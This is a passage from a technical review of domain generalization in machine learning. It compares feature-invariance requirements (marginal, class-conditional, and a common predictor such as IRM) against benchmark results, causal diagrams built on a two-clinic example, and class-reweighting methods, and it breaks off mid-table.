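where p and q are the feature distributions in the training and test data and S is the set of features that occur in only one of them. Suppose a new hospital's scanner leaves a mark on 40% of its images, no training image has such a mark, and everything else is the same. The new feature then contributes half of 0.4, so the diversity shift is 0.2. The maximum is 1, when the two environments have no features in common.

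The table gives test accuracies in percent for standard training and three methods that aim for marginal invariance. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from several hospitals. The first four datasets have mainly diversity shift and the last three mainly correlation shift.

| Dataset | Data used to choose settings | Standard training | DANN | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | training domains | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
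| Office-Home | training domains | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Terra Incognita | training domains | 42.6 | 39.5 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Camelyon17 | a separate validation domain | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Colored MNIST | test domain | 29.9 | 24.5 | 50.7 | 30.0 |
| CelebA | test domain | 87.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| NICO | a separate validation domain | 72.1 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 70.8 |

Ye and colleagues ranked the methods by giving each one a point for every dataset on which it beat standard training by more than standard training's standard error, and subtracting a point for every dataset on which it trailed by more than that. MMD tied for first on the diversity-shift datasets with +2, but scored −1 on the correlation-shift datasets. Group DRO and VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, each scored −1 on the diversity-shift datasets and +1 on the correlation-shift datasets.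 DANN scored −2 on the diversity-shift datasets and had the lowest score on the correlation-shift datasets, −3.

The ranking exaggerates some small differences. On PACS, the standard error for standard training rounded to 0.0, so DANN lost a ranking point for being 0.4 percentage points less accurate, a gap no larger than DANN's own standard error. The accuracies on CelebA and NICO are more informative, since all three methods fell 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points below standard training on both datasets.

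Both classes are equally common in every training domain of CelebA and NICO, so erasing class information can't have caused those losses. NICO has the same structure as Colored MNIST, with the background (forest or grass against snow or beach) in place of the colour. Each kind of background makes up half of the images in both training domains, so an encoder can use the background and still satisfy marginal invariance. This explains why alignment doesn't help, but not why it does worse than standard training.

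MMD scored 50.7% on Colored MNIST, where guessing would score 50%, so the result is weak evidence for marginal invariance. The target in this test is always the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed, so a classifier that guesses beats one that relies on colour. Ye and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the settings for this test, so the search could have selected a network whose features contained almost no class information.

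The definitions of correlation shift and diversity shift assume equal class proportions in the training and test environments, and Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting the data if the proportions differ. The two shifts therefore do not correspond to weak and strong domain-class dependence. The comparison shows how methods cope with a changing spurious attribute, but it provides little evidence about how they cope with unequal proportions.

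Results on Terra Incognita show how much such comparisons depend on experimental details. DANN beat standard training by 1.2 points in DomainBed but lost to it by 3.1 points in the study by Ye and colleagues, though both studies chose settings using the training domains. Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller image network than DomainBed's ResNet-50, and changed the data augmentation and other training details. Two comparisons from January 2026 use ResNet-50 for their photographs, so they do not show how DANN performs with today's much larger pretrained encoders.

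### A target with only one class

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) concerns adaptation to an unlabelled target domain. Its experiments use Waterbirds (landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds), CelebA and Colored MNIST. Each dataset has two classes and a spurious attribute with two values, which gives four groups. Kim and colleagues combined three groups into one labelled source domain and used the rarest group as the target. Every experiment therefore has a single source, although the title says "multi-source".

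The settings for each method were chosen using a small labelled validation set from the target domain, with ten images per class. The table gives target accuracies in percent. CDAN is a variant of DANN whose discriminator receives the class predictor's output along with the features.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the source | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
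| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| CDAN | 46.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |

DANN scored about 12 points lower than standard training on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to alignment matching spurious attributes, such as the background, between source and target. But their design also makes class proportions differ extremely between source and target, because a target made from one group contains only one class.

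Perfectly aligned features force a predictor to assign each class at the same rate in the source and the target, which severely limits accuracy here. The Waterbirds target has 56 images, which is the number of waterbirds on land in the standard training set. Waterbirds make up 22% of the other images in that set, so a predictor with perfectly aligned features and no source errors would call 22% of the target images waterbirds and be wrong about the rest. The CelebA target has 1,387 images, which is the number of blond men in its standard training set. About 14% of the other images show blond people, so the same predictor would reach only about 14% accuracy there. DANN's scores of 35.8% and 23.5% lie between these limits and the scores of standard training, as expected if DANN partially aligned the features. The mismatch in class proportions could explain the losses as well as the backgrounds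 could, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

In the same study, DANN did well when the target contained equal numbers of each class. With 100 unlabelled target images of each digit, it raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.0% when adapting from the house numbers of SVHN to MNIST, from 63.4% to 82.0% from MNIST to the postal digits of USPS, and from 60.4% to 74.8% from USPS to MNIST. With only ten images per digit, it still helped in the first two tasks but scored 51.1% in the third, worse than no adaptation. Class proportions may explain the contrast, but the digit tasks also lack the strong spurious attributes of Waterbirds and CelebA, which could also explain it.

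Kim and colleagues' own method, which does not align features, trains an encoder on the whole source, draws ten random subsamples, and fits a classifier to each. It labels each target image with a weighted mixture of the ten classifiers' predictions. It searches for the mixture weights and small shifts in the target features that maximize the loss within set limits, and trains the final model to minimize that worst-case loss. A subsample that contains more of an unusual group can thus influence the labels more than it would in ordinary training.

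The method's high scores should be read with some caution because the target contains only one class, so a model that assigned every image to that class would score 100%. The labelled validation images come from the same target, so tuning on them also selects for a bias towards that class. The version tuned without target labels avoids this selection bias and still scored far above DANN, but accuracy on one class can't show whether the model still recognizes the other.

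This version of Colored MNIST is too extreme to distinguish the alignment methods. The colour of every target image matches the wrong class, so any classifier that relies on colour scores close to zero. A group-based method trained with labelled target images scored 73.1%, so the network could learn the task from suitable data.

### Class proportions that differ by design

The other January 2026 study comes closer to testing the dependence itself. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, sampled images from VLCS, PACS and Office-Home so as to control how common each class was in each source domain. They created three settings:

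- In a mild setting, the class proportions are moderately uneven and differ between domains.
- In a shared-tail setting, a few classes are common and many are rare, in roughly the same pattern in every domain. Domain and class are therefore only weakly related, although the classes are very unequal.
- In an opposed-tail setting, classes that are common in one domain are rare in another. On Office-Home, the commonest class outnumbers the rarest by up to 75 to 1 within a single source domain.

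In the paper that proposes NDCL, the settings for each method were chosen with a validation set drawn from the source domains and balanced across them. The table gives average accuracies on the held-out domain, in percent, with NDCL in the last column.

| Setting | Dataset | Standard training | DANN | NDCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | VLCS | 74.4 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Mild | PACS | 82.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
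| Opposed tails | VLCS | 54.9 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Opposed tails | PACS | 67.9 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Opposed tails | Office-Home | 52.3 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

DANN beat standard training in four of the five comparisons and lost the other by half a point. In the mild setting it also did better on the rarest classes, with 62.8% against 58.6% on VLCS and 76.1% against 71.5% on PACS. These results are evidence against the claim that unequal class proportions make DANN harmful in ordinary use.

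Results varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. In the opposed-tail setting on PACS, DANN gained 5.0 points when art paintings were the target and lost 7.5 when sketches were. On VLCS, more than half of its total gain came from one target, the Caltech photographs, where it scored 87.2% against 74.2% for standard training. The standard error of the standard-training score was 11.2 points, so that gain is very uncertain.

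Classes are very unequal in both the shared-tail and opposed-tail settings, but their proportions differ strongly between domains only in the opposed-tail setting, so comparing the two should show the effect of the dependence between domain and class. With art paintings from PACS as the target, DANN's advantage fell from 7.7 points with shared tails to 5.0 with opposed tails, as the theory would suggest, but with the art images from Office-Home as the target, DANN went from 1.8 points behind to 0.7 ahead.

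Even this comparison does not isolate the dependence, because the opposed-tail setting also makes some domains much larger than others. On Office-Home, the largest source domain has 7 to 14 times as many images as the smallest. Johansson and colleagues ran a cleaner test when they removed digits from the target one at a time, although that test concerns adaptation and uses much simpler images.

The losses may have been small partly because the methods did not align the features very closely. On Office-Home with opposed tails, Cao and colleagues measured a distance between the source domains' feature distributions of 0.84 after standard training and 0.70 after training with MMD, with standard errors of about 0.1. A method that combines adversarial alignment with synthetic images for rare classes left the domains farther apart, at 1.38. They did not report the distance for DANN, but if its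 alignment was similarly weak, the minimum errors calculated for perfectly invariant features would not apply.

An additional experiment on PACS used a more extreme imbalance to look for mismatched classes. People were the most common class in one domain and among the rarest in another, with a ratio of 400 to 1 between the most common and rarest classes. Class separation, measured by AUC on validation images from the source domains, fell under this imbalance and fell further with alignment. The most common class in each domain also lay closest to the average of that domain's features, and the distance between two domains was similar to the distance between their most common classes. An encoder that brings the domains together would therefore tend to match people in one style with a different subject in another. This is direct evidence for the mechanism behind the theory, but the imbalance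 was far greater than in the original PACS images.

NDCL aligns the domains one class at a time, bringing each class's average predictions closer together across domains. It also pushes the predictions for different classes apart and gives more weight to difficult examples within each class. On Office-Home, removing the alignment reduced accuracy by 1.1 points with shared tails and by 2.3 points with opposed tails. Alignment therefore helped about twice as much when the class proportions differed between domains, although the difference in domain sizes may account for some of that.

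## Choosing which independence to ask for

DANN and C-DANN place different requirements on the features, and neither requirement suits every dataset. A developer can choose among four options before changing anything else about the training. The table matches common methods to the first three options, following *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022).

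| Option | Requirement | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Features are independent of the domain | DANN, MMD, CORAL |
| Class-conditional invariance | Features are independent of the domain within each class | C-DANN |
| One predictor for all domains | The same features indicate each class with the same probability in every domain | IRM, VREx |
| No independence | None | Standard training |

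The chain rule used earlier shows how the three requirements are related:

$$I(d;y) + I(h;d|y) = I(h;d) + I(d;y|h).$$

Marginal invariance means that I(h;d) = 0, class-conditional invariance means that I(h;d|y) = 0, and a common predictor means that I(d;y|h) = 0. The sum I(h;d) + I(d;y|h) is at least I(d;y), which is 0.531 bits for the two clinics, so no features can satisfy both marginal invariance and the common-predictor requirement. Marginal and class-conditional invariance can hold together only if the features carry no information about the diagnosis. Class-conditional invariance and a common predictor are compatible if the features determine the class, but generally not otherwise. A developer therefore usually has to choose between the requirements, and the right choice depends on how the data arose.

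### Four ways the clinics' data could arise

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a property Z that should not affect the prediction. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if, with probability 1,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z'. For the clinics, let Z be the make of scanner. The prediction should then be the same whichever machine scanned the patient. Clinics seldom scan a patient on both machines, so a developer can't check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derived an independence that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy and that ordinary data can test. Passing the test is not proof, because the distributions of predictions can match while individual predictions still change with the scanner.

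Suppose the useful sign in an image is a shadow, which looks the same on both scanners. In the diagrams below, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. If the diagnosis comes from a later biopsy, illness causes the shadow:

$$\text{scanner} \leftarrow \text{clinic} \rightarrow \text{illness} \rightarrow \text{shadow}$$

The shadow appears in a larger share of scans at clinic A than at clinic B, but only because a larger share of clinic A's patients are ill. Among patients with the same diagnosis, ill or healthy, the shadow is equally common at both clinics. A predictor that uses the shadow therefore satisfies class-conditional invariance but violates marginal invariance.

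The arrows change if the label is a doctor's reading of the image, because the shadow then causes the label. Suppose both clinics see the same kinds of patients, but clinic A's doctors diagnose illness more readily:

$$\text{scanner} \leftarrow \text{clinic} \rightarrow \text{diagnosis} \leftarrow \text{shadow}$$

In this case, the shadow is equally common on both scanners overall, so marginal invariance is the correct requirement. The shadow and the clinic both affect the diagnosis, so they become correlated among patients with the same diagnosis. For example, if clinic B's doctors are reluctant to diagnose illness, the patients they call ill are especially likely to have a shadow.

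The selection of data can also produce the dependence. Suppose both clinics see the same patients and diagnose them by the same rule, but the archive that supplies the training data discards most of clinic B's ill patients:

$$\text{scanner} \rightarrow \text{archived} \leftarrow \text{diagnosis} \leftarrow \text{shadow}$$

Shadows are then rarer among clinic B's archived images overall, but equally common across clinics among archived images with the same diagnosis. The correct requirement is again class-conditional invariance.

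In the remaining case, doctors at both clinics follow the same rule but see different patients:

$$\text{scanner} \leftarrow \text{clinic} \rightarrow \text{shadow} \rightarrow \text{diagnosis}$$

More of clinic A's patients have a shadow, so marginal invariance fails. If the shadow doesn't fully determine the diagnosis, class-conditional invariance generally fails too. But a shadow leads to a given diagnosis with the same probability at both clinics, so one predictor can serve both. Veitch and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that nothing else links Z to the part of the input that Z doesn't affect. They acknowledge that their procedure would discard too much information here.

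Their theorem covers the other three cases under these conditions:

| Causal direction | Link between class and Z | Further condition | Necessary independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class causes input | Common cause, selection or both | None | Prediction independent of Z within each class |
| Input causes class | Possibly a common cause, but no selection | None | Prediction independent of Z |
| Input causes class | Possibly selection, but no common cause | Purely spurious link | Prediction independent of Z within each class |

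A link between Z and the class is purely spurious if, once we know Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the class. The theorem gives no rule for cases where the input causes the class and both a common cause and selection are present.

Veitch and colleagues also warn against treating Z as a domain label. Scanner and clinic are interchangeable here only because each clinic has a single make of scanner. For product reviews, Z might be the star rating and the domain the website. There is no reason to assume that the website has no effect on a review's quality.

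### The best case for marginal invariance

The example with different diagnostic habits shows how marginal invariance can be correct even though domain and class are dependent. Suppose half of the patients at each clinic have a shadow, and the doctors diagnose illness at these rates:

| | Shadow | No shadow | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Clinic B | 60% | 10% | 35% |

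Clinic and diagnosis share 0.066 bits of information. The shadow is independent of the clinic overall, but among patients diagnosed as ill, 69% have a shadow at clinic A and 86% at clinic B. A class-conditional penalty would therefore push the encoder to discard the shadow, which is the only feature that describes the patient. A marginal penalty would remove information about the scanner and let the encoder keep the shadow.

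The earlier theorems about lost class information still apply. Removing information about the scanner raises the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 0.720 to 0.811 bits. But the lost information is about the doctors' habits, and the best possible accuracy is 75% with or without it.

Veitch and colleagues also proved when such a predictor carries over to new data, for squared-error or cross-entropy loss. The training and target data must follow the same causal diagram and have the same overall class proportions. They may differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the rule for selecting data. The counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest target loss of any counterfactually invariant predictor, provided that one of these conditions holds:

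- The class causes the input.
- The input causes the class, there is no common cause, and the link is purely spurious.
- The input causes the class, there is no selection, the link is purely spurious, and the effects on the class are additive.

With U for the common cause, additive effects mean that

$$y = g(\text{unaffected part of the input}) + \tilde g(U) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise averages zero for every value of the unaffected part. The table of diagnosis rates meets this condition, because being at clinic A adds 30 percentage points with or without a shadow. If the two clinics exchanged scanners, a predictor based on the shadow would be unaffected. The theorem does not cover a move to a new clinic with a different illness rate, because the class proportions would change.

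Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful evidence. Suppose one make of scanner leaves a mark only on images of ill patients. The mark proves illness, but an invariant predictor can't use it, because another make of scanner would not have produced it. Veitch and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that their predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss.

### Tests with matched and mismatched penalties

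Veitch and colleagues tested their rule by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one task, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, so the text caused the class. In the other, it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, so the class influenced the text. Z was the star rating in both tasks.

The class matched the rating in 30% of the training reviews. On a test set where they matched in 80%, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than guessing. As the theory predicts, accuracy was most robust with the marginal penalty on the helpfulness task and with the conditional penalty on the tag task. Using the marginal penalty on the tag task made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty.

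These results support the rule when the causal structure is known. The researchers created the link in the helpfulness data themselves by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The tests therefore don't show whether a developer can identify the right structure in data collected by someone else.

### Why no fixed constraint suits every shift

Kaur and colleagues extended the analysis to data with several spurious attributes. They asked which independence holds between an attribute and the useful features of the input, assuming that those features cause the class:

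| Relation between attribute and class | Independent overall? | Independent within each class? |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | Yes | Yes |
| Class affects attribute | No | Yes |
| Common cause | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |

Neither column has "yes" in every row. Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that no single independence constraint is valid for all four relations. So for any method that always uses the same constraint, there is some dataset on which its loss changes when the link between attribute and class changes. This is true even with only one attribute.

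The theorem depends on the direction of causation. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues repeat the analysis for the case where the class causes the useful features, and find that independence within each class holds in all four rows. Class-conditional invariance is therefore a reasonable default for biopsy-confirmed illness, where the illness causes the signs in the image.

If the useful features themselves vary between domains, only comparisons within a domain remain valid. Kaur and colleagues demonstrated this with small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was strongly linked to category in the training domains and unrelated to it in the test domain, and each domain contained different toys. They trained networks to make the features independent of lighting in four ways:

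| Images compared across lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images | 72.7% |
| Images from the same domain | 76.2% |
| Images of the same category | 79.7% |
| Images of the same category and domain | 85.4% |

Even the wrong constraints beat standard training, which reached 65.5%, when their weights were well chosen. Kaur and colleagues chose those weights using validation data that resembled the test domain. When they increased the weight on the constraint that compares images within a domain but ignores category, accuracy fell below 40%. With the correct constraint, accuracy stayed steady as the weight increased, so choosing the right independence also makes the choice of weight less critical.

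The four constraints can be compared more fairly with each other than with existing methods. DANN scored 64.6% on the same task, but it received only domain labels, while the networks in the table also used lighting labels.

Data alone rarely identify the right constraint. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is related to the class, but it can distinguish the kinds of relation only under restrictive conditions. Kaur and colleagues therefore rely on knowledge of how people collected the data. For example, they treat the hospital as unrelated to the class in the Camelyon17 tissue images, an assumption that would be wrong for the chest X-rays described earlier.

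### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns the common-predictor requirement into an optimization problem. With Φ for the encoder, w for the class predictor and R_d for the average loss in domain d, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R_d(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } d.$$

This is too hard to solve directly. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the common approximation IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the log-odds of the classes and w is a single number that multiplies them:

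$$\min_\Phi \sum_d\left[R_d(\Phi) + \gamma\left(\frac{\partial R_d(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that domain.

Suppose a mark on the image agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, while a shadow agrees 75% of the time at both. These are the rates for colour and digit in Colored MNIST. Standard training on the mark gives a confidence of 85%, which is too low at the first hospital and too high at the second. The derivatives of the loss at the two hospitals are −0.087 and 0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A predictor that uses the shadow has no penalty, but its loss summed over the two hospitals is 0.28 nats higher. With the penalty included, the shadow predictor has the lower total if the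 penalty weight γ is above about 19.

Grunenwald and colleagues used a weight of 100 for their main tests on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They linked an irrelevant feature to the class through a direct effect, a common cause or selection, and varied the strength of the link between two training domains. When they reversed the link in the test data, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than standard training across all nine combinations of text type and link type. When the link stayed the same, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

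They kept the classes balanced in every domain because IRM handles label shift badly. Suppose that, at both clinics, illness causes a shadow in 80% of ill patients, and 20% of healthy patients also have one. If 90% of patients are ill at clinic A and 10% at clinic B, a patient with a shadow has a 97% chance of being ill at clinic A and a 31% chance at clinic B. The best predictor therefore differs between the clinics, and IRM penalizes using the shadow even though the shadow satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly. This makes IRM a poor choice for the original two clinics unless the features determine the diagnosis or the developer first removes the difference in class proportions.

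The penalty also misses a shortcut that is equally strong in every training domain. If a hidden cause affects the class differently in each domain, a stable predictor may not exist. Even a change in how common the hidden cause is can change the best predictor.

Large networks may satisfy the penalty without generalizing. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this risk by training only a linear layer on fixed features. Kaur and colleagues trained the whole network in their colour-shift test, and IRM scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

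### The case for keeping domain information

None of these requirements is necessary if the model will serve the same clinics with the same mix of patients. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that methods for new distributions are not the obvious choice when training and test data come from the same process.

If illness rates will persist, p(y|d) is legitimate evidence. With the 80% shadow just described, a predictor that uses only the shadow is 80% accurate at both clinics. One that is also given the clinic can reach 90% by calling everyone at clinic A ill and everyone at clinic B healthy. The shadow still improves the predicted probabilities, but it doesn't change the most likely diagnosis.

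Sometimes a predictor needs to know the domain because the same input means different things in different domains. In *Domain Adaptation with Invariant Representation Learning*, Stojanov, Li and colleagues prove that if identical inputs have opposite labels in two domains, any predictor that ignores the domain has a joint error of at least 1 on those inputs. They expect this problem mainly in data with few measurements per example, as in science and healthcare. Images usually contain enough clues to identify their domain. Their method gives the encoder both the input and its domain label.

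Reddy and colleagues make a stronger claim about hidden causes that affect both input and class and whose distribution varies between domains. With ŷ for the prediction, they state that

$$I(y;\hat y) = I(h;y|d) - I(h;y|\hat y).$$

The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the class within each domain. The second is what the predictor fails to use. They conclude that good prediction requires relationships specific to each domain.

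The proof does not establish this in general. For the case where the class causes the input, it assumes both I(h;d) ≥ I(h;d|y) and I(d;y|h) ≥ I(d;y). By the chain rule, I(h;d) − I(h;d|y) equals I(d;y) − I(d;y|h), so both inequalities can hold only if these differences are zero. In the two-clinic example with features that record the diagnosis and the scanner, both differences are 0.531 bits. A perfect prediction carries 1 bit about the diagnosis, but the formula gives 0.469 bits.

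Their simulation is still a valid example of the problem. The outcome rises with the input inside each domain, but domains with higher inputs have lower outcomes on average, so a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. IRM, VREx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the positive relationship.

Reddy and colleagues also compared five methods on the tabular datasets above. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, averaged 77.0% accuracy in new domains. An ordinary neural network averaged 73.3%, Group DRO 72.3%, IRM 64.9% and VREx 63.1%. These averages come from five random choices of settings, which disadvantages methods that need a carefully chosen penalty weight. None of the five methods fits a separate relationship for each domain, so the results don't directly test the claim.

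Their tests of which columns to include are also less decisive than they first appear. XGBoost's accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with only the clearly causal columns. Adding the arguably causal columns raised it to 76.7%, and adding the remaining columns raised it only slightly more, to 77.0%. For the neural network, adding the remaining columns reduced accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%.

### Methods that retain domain-specific features

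Some methods keep domain-specific features alongside invariant ones, such as the ocean background that may appear with a fish in photographs but not in sketches. In *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) train one encoder to produce features from which a discriminator cannot identify the domain, and another to produce features from which a classifier can. A penalty reduces the covariance between the two sets of features, and the class predictor uses both. To favour domain-specific features that are useful in other domains, they repeatedly treat some source domains as new during training. They acknowledge that domain-specific information may still be irrelevant in the target domain.

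*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows each class to form several clusters in feature space, so dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches need not have similar features. It also derives a lower bound on the information lost by making features invariant. If photographs carry 0.9 bits about the class and sketches carry 0.6, features whose joint distribution with the class is the same in both styles lose at least 0.3 bits on the photographs. This bound does not apply when domain and class are dependent, because a shared joint distribution would require the same class proportions in both domains.

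Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, ask when background features can improve a prediction from invariant ones. Their answer is that the background must still carry information about the class once the invariant features are known. A desert background can help to identify an animal that might be a cow or a camel, for instance. For two classes, if the invariant features c and the background b are independent within each class, the evidence combines as

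$$\operatorname{logit} p(y|c,b) = \operatorname{logit} p(y|c) + \operatorname{logit} p(y|b) - \operatorname{logit} p(y),$$

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose camels and cows are equally common, the animal's shape gives camel a probability of 60%, and the background gives 90%. Together they give 93%. If 80% of all the animals were camels, the same two probabilities would give only 77%, because both would already reflect how common camels are.

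An earlier method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses predictions from the invariant features to relearn how the background relates to the class in the target domain. Li and colleagues point out that this method assumes p(y|c) is the same in every domain, which label shift violates. Their own method learns adjustable class proportions and combines predictors for the different training domains, giving more weight to domains with similar backgrounds. They report better results than invariant-only methods on synthetic data and standard benchmarks.

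The theory behind their method requires, among other conditions, at least one more domain than there are background variables. With three source domains, as in the usual PACS test, it would therefore cover at most two such variables. Similarity can also be misleading, since a new clinic may have clinic A's scanner but clinic B's mix of patients.

### When domain information becomes harmful

Knowing the clinic raises accuracy from 80% to 90% only if the illness rates persist. If the rate at clinic A falls below 80%, calling everyone there ill becomes less accurate than relying on the shadow. If the two clinics' rates reverse, predicting from the clinic is only 10% accurate. In tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, the accuracy of a standard model for book reviews fell from 81.4% to 11.7% when a shortcut's correlation with the label reversed, while the accuracy of IRM fell from 75.8% to 67.2%.

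When the class causes the input, a developer can keep the features class-conditionally invariant and factor in the illness rate afterwards. A shadow is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, so it multiplies the odds of illness by four. At clinic A, the odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 97%. If the illness rate there later falls to 50%, the developer can repeat the calculation to get 80% without retraining the encoder, but needs to know or estimate the new rate.

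Fairness requirements can also rule out using domain information that is accurate and stable. Reddy and colleagues explicitly set aside cases where the domain carries sensitive information. Veitch and colleagues note that if Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, marginal invariance of the predictions corresponds to demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions in each group. Class-conditional invariance corresponds to equalized odds, meaning equal error rates across groups within each class. If a rule requires one of these, the developer has to satisfy it regardless of what caused the dependence, and accept the loss of accuracy.

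### Options by deployment

| What is known about deployment | Reasonable choice | Condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains, with stable class proportions | No independence; let the model use the domain | A reversal can be very costly |
| Class causes input; target proportions are known | Class-conditional invariance, then adjust predictions to the target proportions | The useful features of each class must be the same in every domain |
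| Class causes input; target proportions are unknown | Class-conditional invariance | Probabilities may be wrong until the developer estimates the proportions |
| Labels are judgements of the input; domains have the same inputs but different standards | Marginal invariance | Useful features are lost if the inputs also differ |
| One rule assigns labels everywhere; domains have different inputs | One predictor for all domains | IRM detects only shortcuts that vary between training domains |
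| Class and domain influenced which examples entered the training data | Class-conditional invariance | Selection must not depend directly on the useful features |
| The same input indicates different classes in different domains | No independence; use a domain-specific model | A new domain usually needs some labels |
| A rule requires equal rates of positive predictions | Marginal invariance | Errors are unavoidable if the true rates differ |
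| A rule requires equal error rates within each class | Class-conditional invariance | The model cannot use group-specific class proportions |
| The cause of the dependence is unknown | Standard training, compared with class-conditional invariance on a held-out domain | The held-out domain may not resemble the target |

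## Rebalancing classes within each domain

When the class causes the input, as with biopsy-confirmed illness, the simplest fix is to change the training data so that every domain has the same class proportions. I(d;y) is then zero, and features that record the diagnosis no longer help the discriminator. *Adversarial Alignment of Class Prediction Uncertainties for Domain Adaptation* (2018) gave the same reason for weighting the classes, but it had no target labels and used predicted classes instead, which raises other problems. The methods below need a class label for every training example.

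### The weights

Give each example from domain d and class y the weight

$$w(d,y) = \frac{p(d)\,p(y)}{p(d,y)}.$$

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) call the result a jointly balanced distribution in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. In the two-clinic example, ill patients at clinic A make up 45% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. Healthy patients at clinic A make up 5% and get a weight of 5. The weights at clinic B are the same with the diagnoses swapped. If each clinic has 500 patients, the weights make the 450 with the common diagnosis count as 250, and the 50 with the rare one also count as 250. A discriminator given features that record only the diagnosis then identifies the clinic 50% of the time instead of 90%.

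Balancing the classes overall, or the domains overall, doesn't remove the correlation between class and domain. In the example, half of all patients are ill and half come from each clinic, yet the mutual information between clinic and diagnosis is 0.531 bits.

On the weighted data, the chain rule reduces to

$$I(h;d|y) = I(h;d) + I(d;y|h).$$

The last term is zero if the features determine the class. Removing all domain information from the features then also makes them invariant within each class, so one ordinary discriminator can replace separate ones for each class.

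### Weighting one loss or both

A developer can apply the weights to the domain loss alone or to the class loss as well. C-DANN does something like weighting the domain loss alone. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), one of C-DANN's discriminators compares the domains after normalizing for their class proportions.

Weighting only the domain loss removes the penalty on class information, but the class loss still rewards the encoder for recognizing the clinic. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the image also reveals the scanner. In the original data, the shadow alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, while the shadow and scanner together leave 0.36. With an unweighted class loss, features containing only the shadow achieve a better objective than features containing both if the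 invariance weight γ is above about 0.36. With both losses weighted, the scanner provides no information about the diagnosis, so dropping it improves the objective at any positive γ.

The weights on the class loss also determine the class frequencies reflected in the final predictor's probabilities. Suppose clinic A supplied nine times as many patients as clinic B, so that 82% of all patients were ill. The share of ill patients in the class loss stays at 82% if the developer weights only the domain loss, or weights both losses with the formula above. It becomes 50% if the developer gives every class an equal share in both losses. For a patient with a shadow, a predictor that uses only the shadow would give a 95% probability of illness with the 82% share and 80% with the 50% share. Neither probability is right for a clinic with a different illness rate, so the developer still has to adjust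 the probabilities for deployment.

### How much data the weights leave

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, which the paper on the software package *weightflow* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 patients from the two clinics, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 900 × 0.31 + 100 × 25, or about 2,778. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000²/2,778, or 360 patients. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as a paper on another package, *balance* (2023), points out. Here the weights depend on the diagnosis, but 360 is still correct for estimating the average loss if the loss varies equally within all four groups.

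If a share r of each clinic's patients has the diagnosis that is rare there, the effective sample is 4r(1 − r) times the actual one:

| Share with the rare diagnosis | Rare patients per clinic | Weight of each | Effective sample out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
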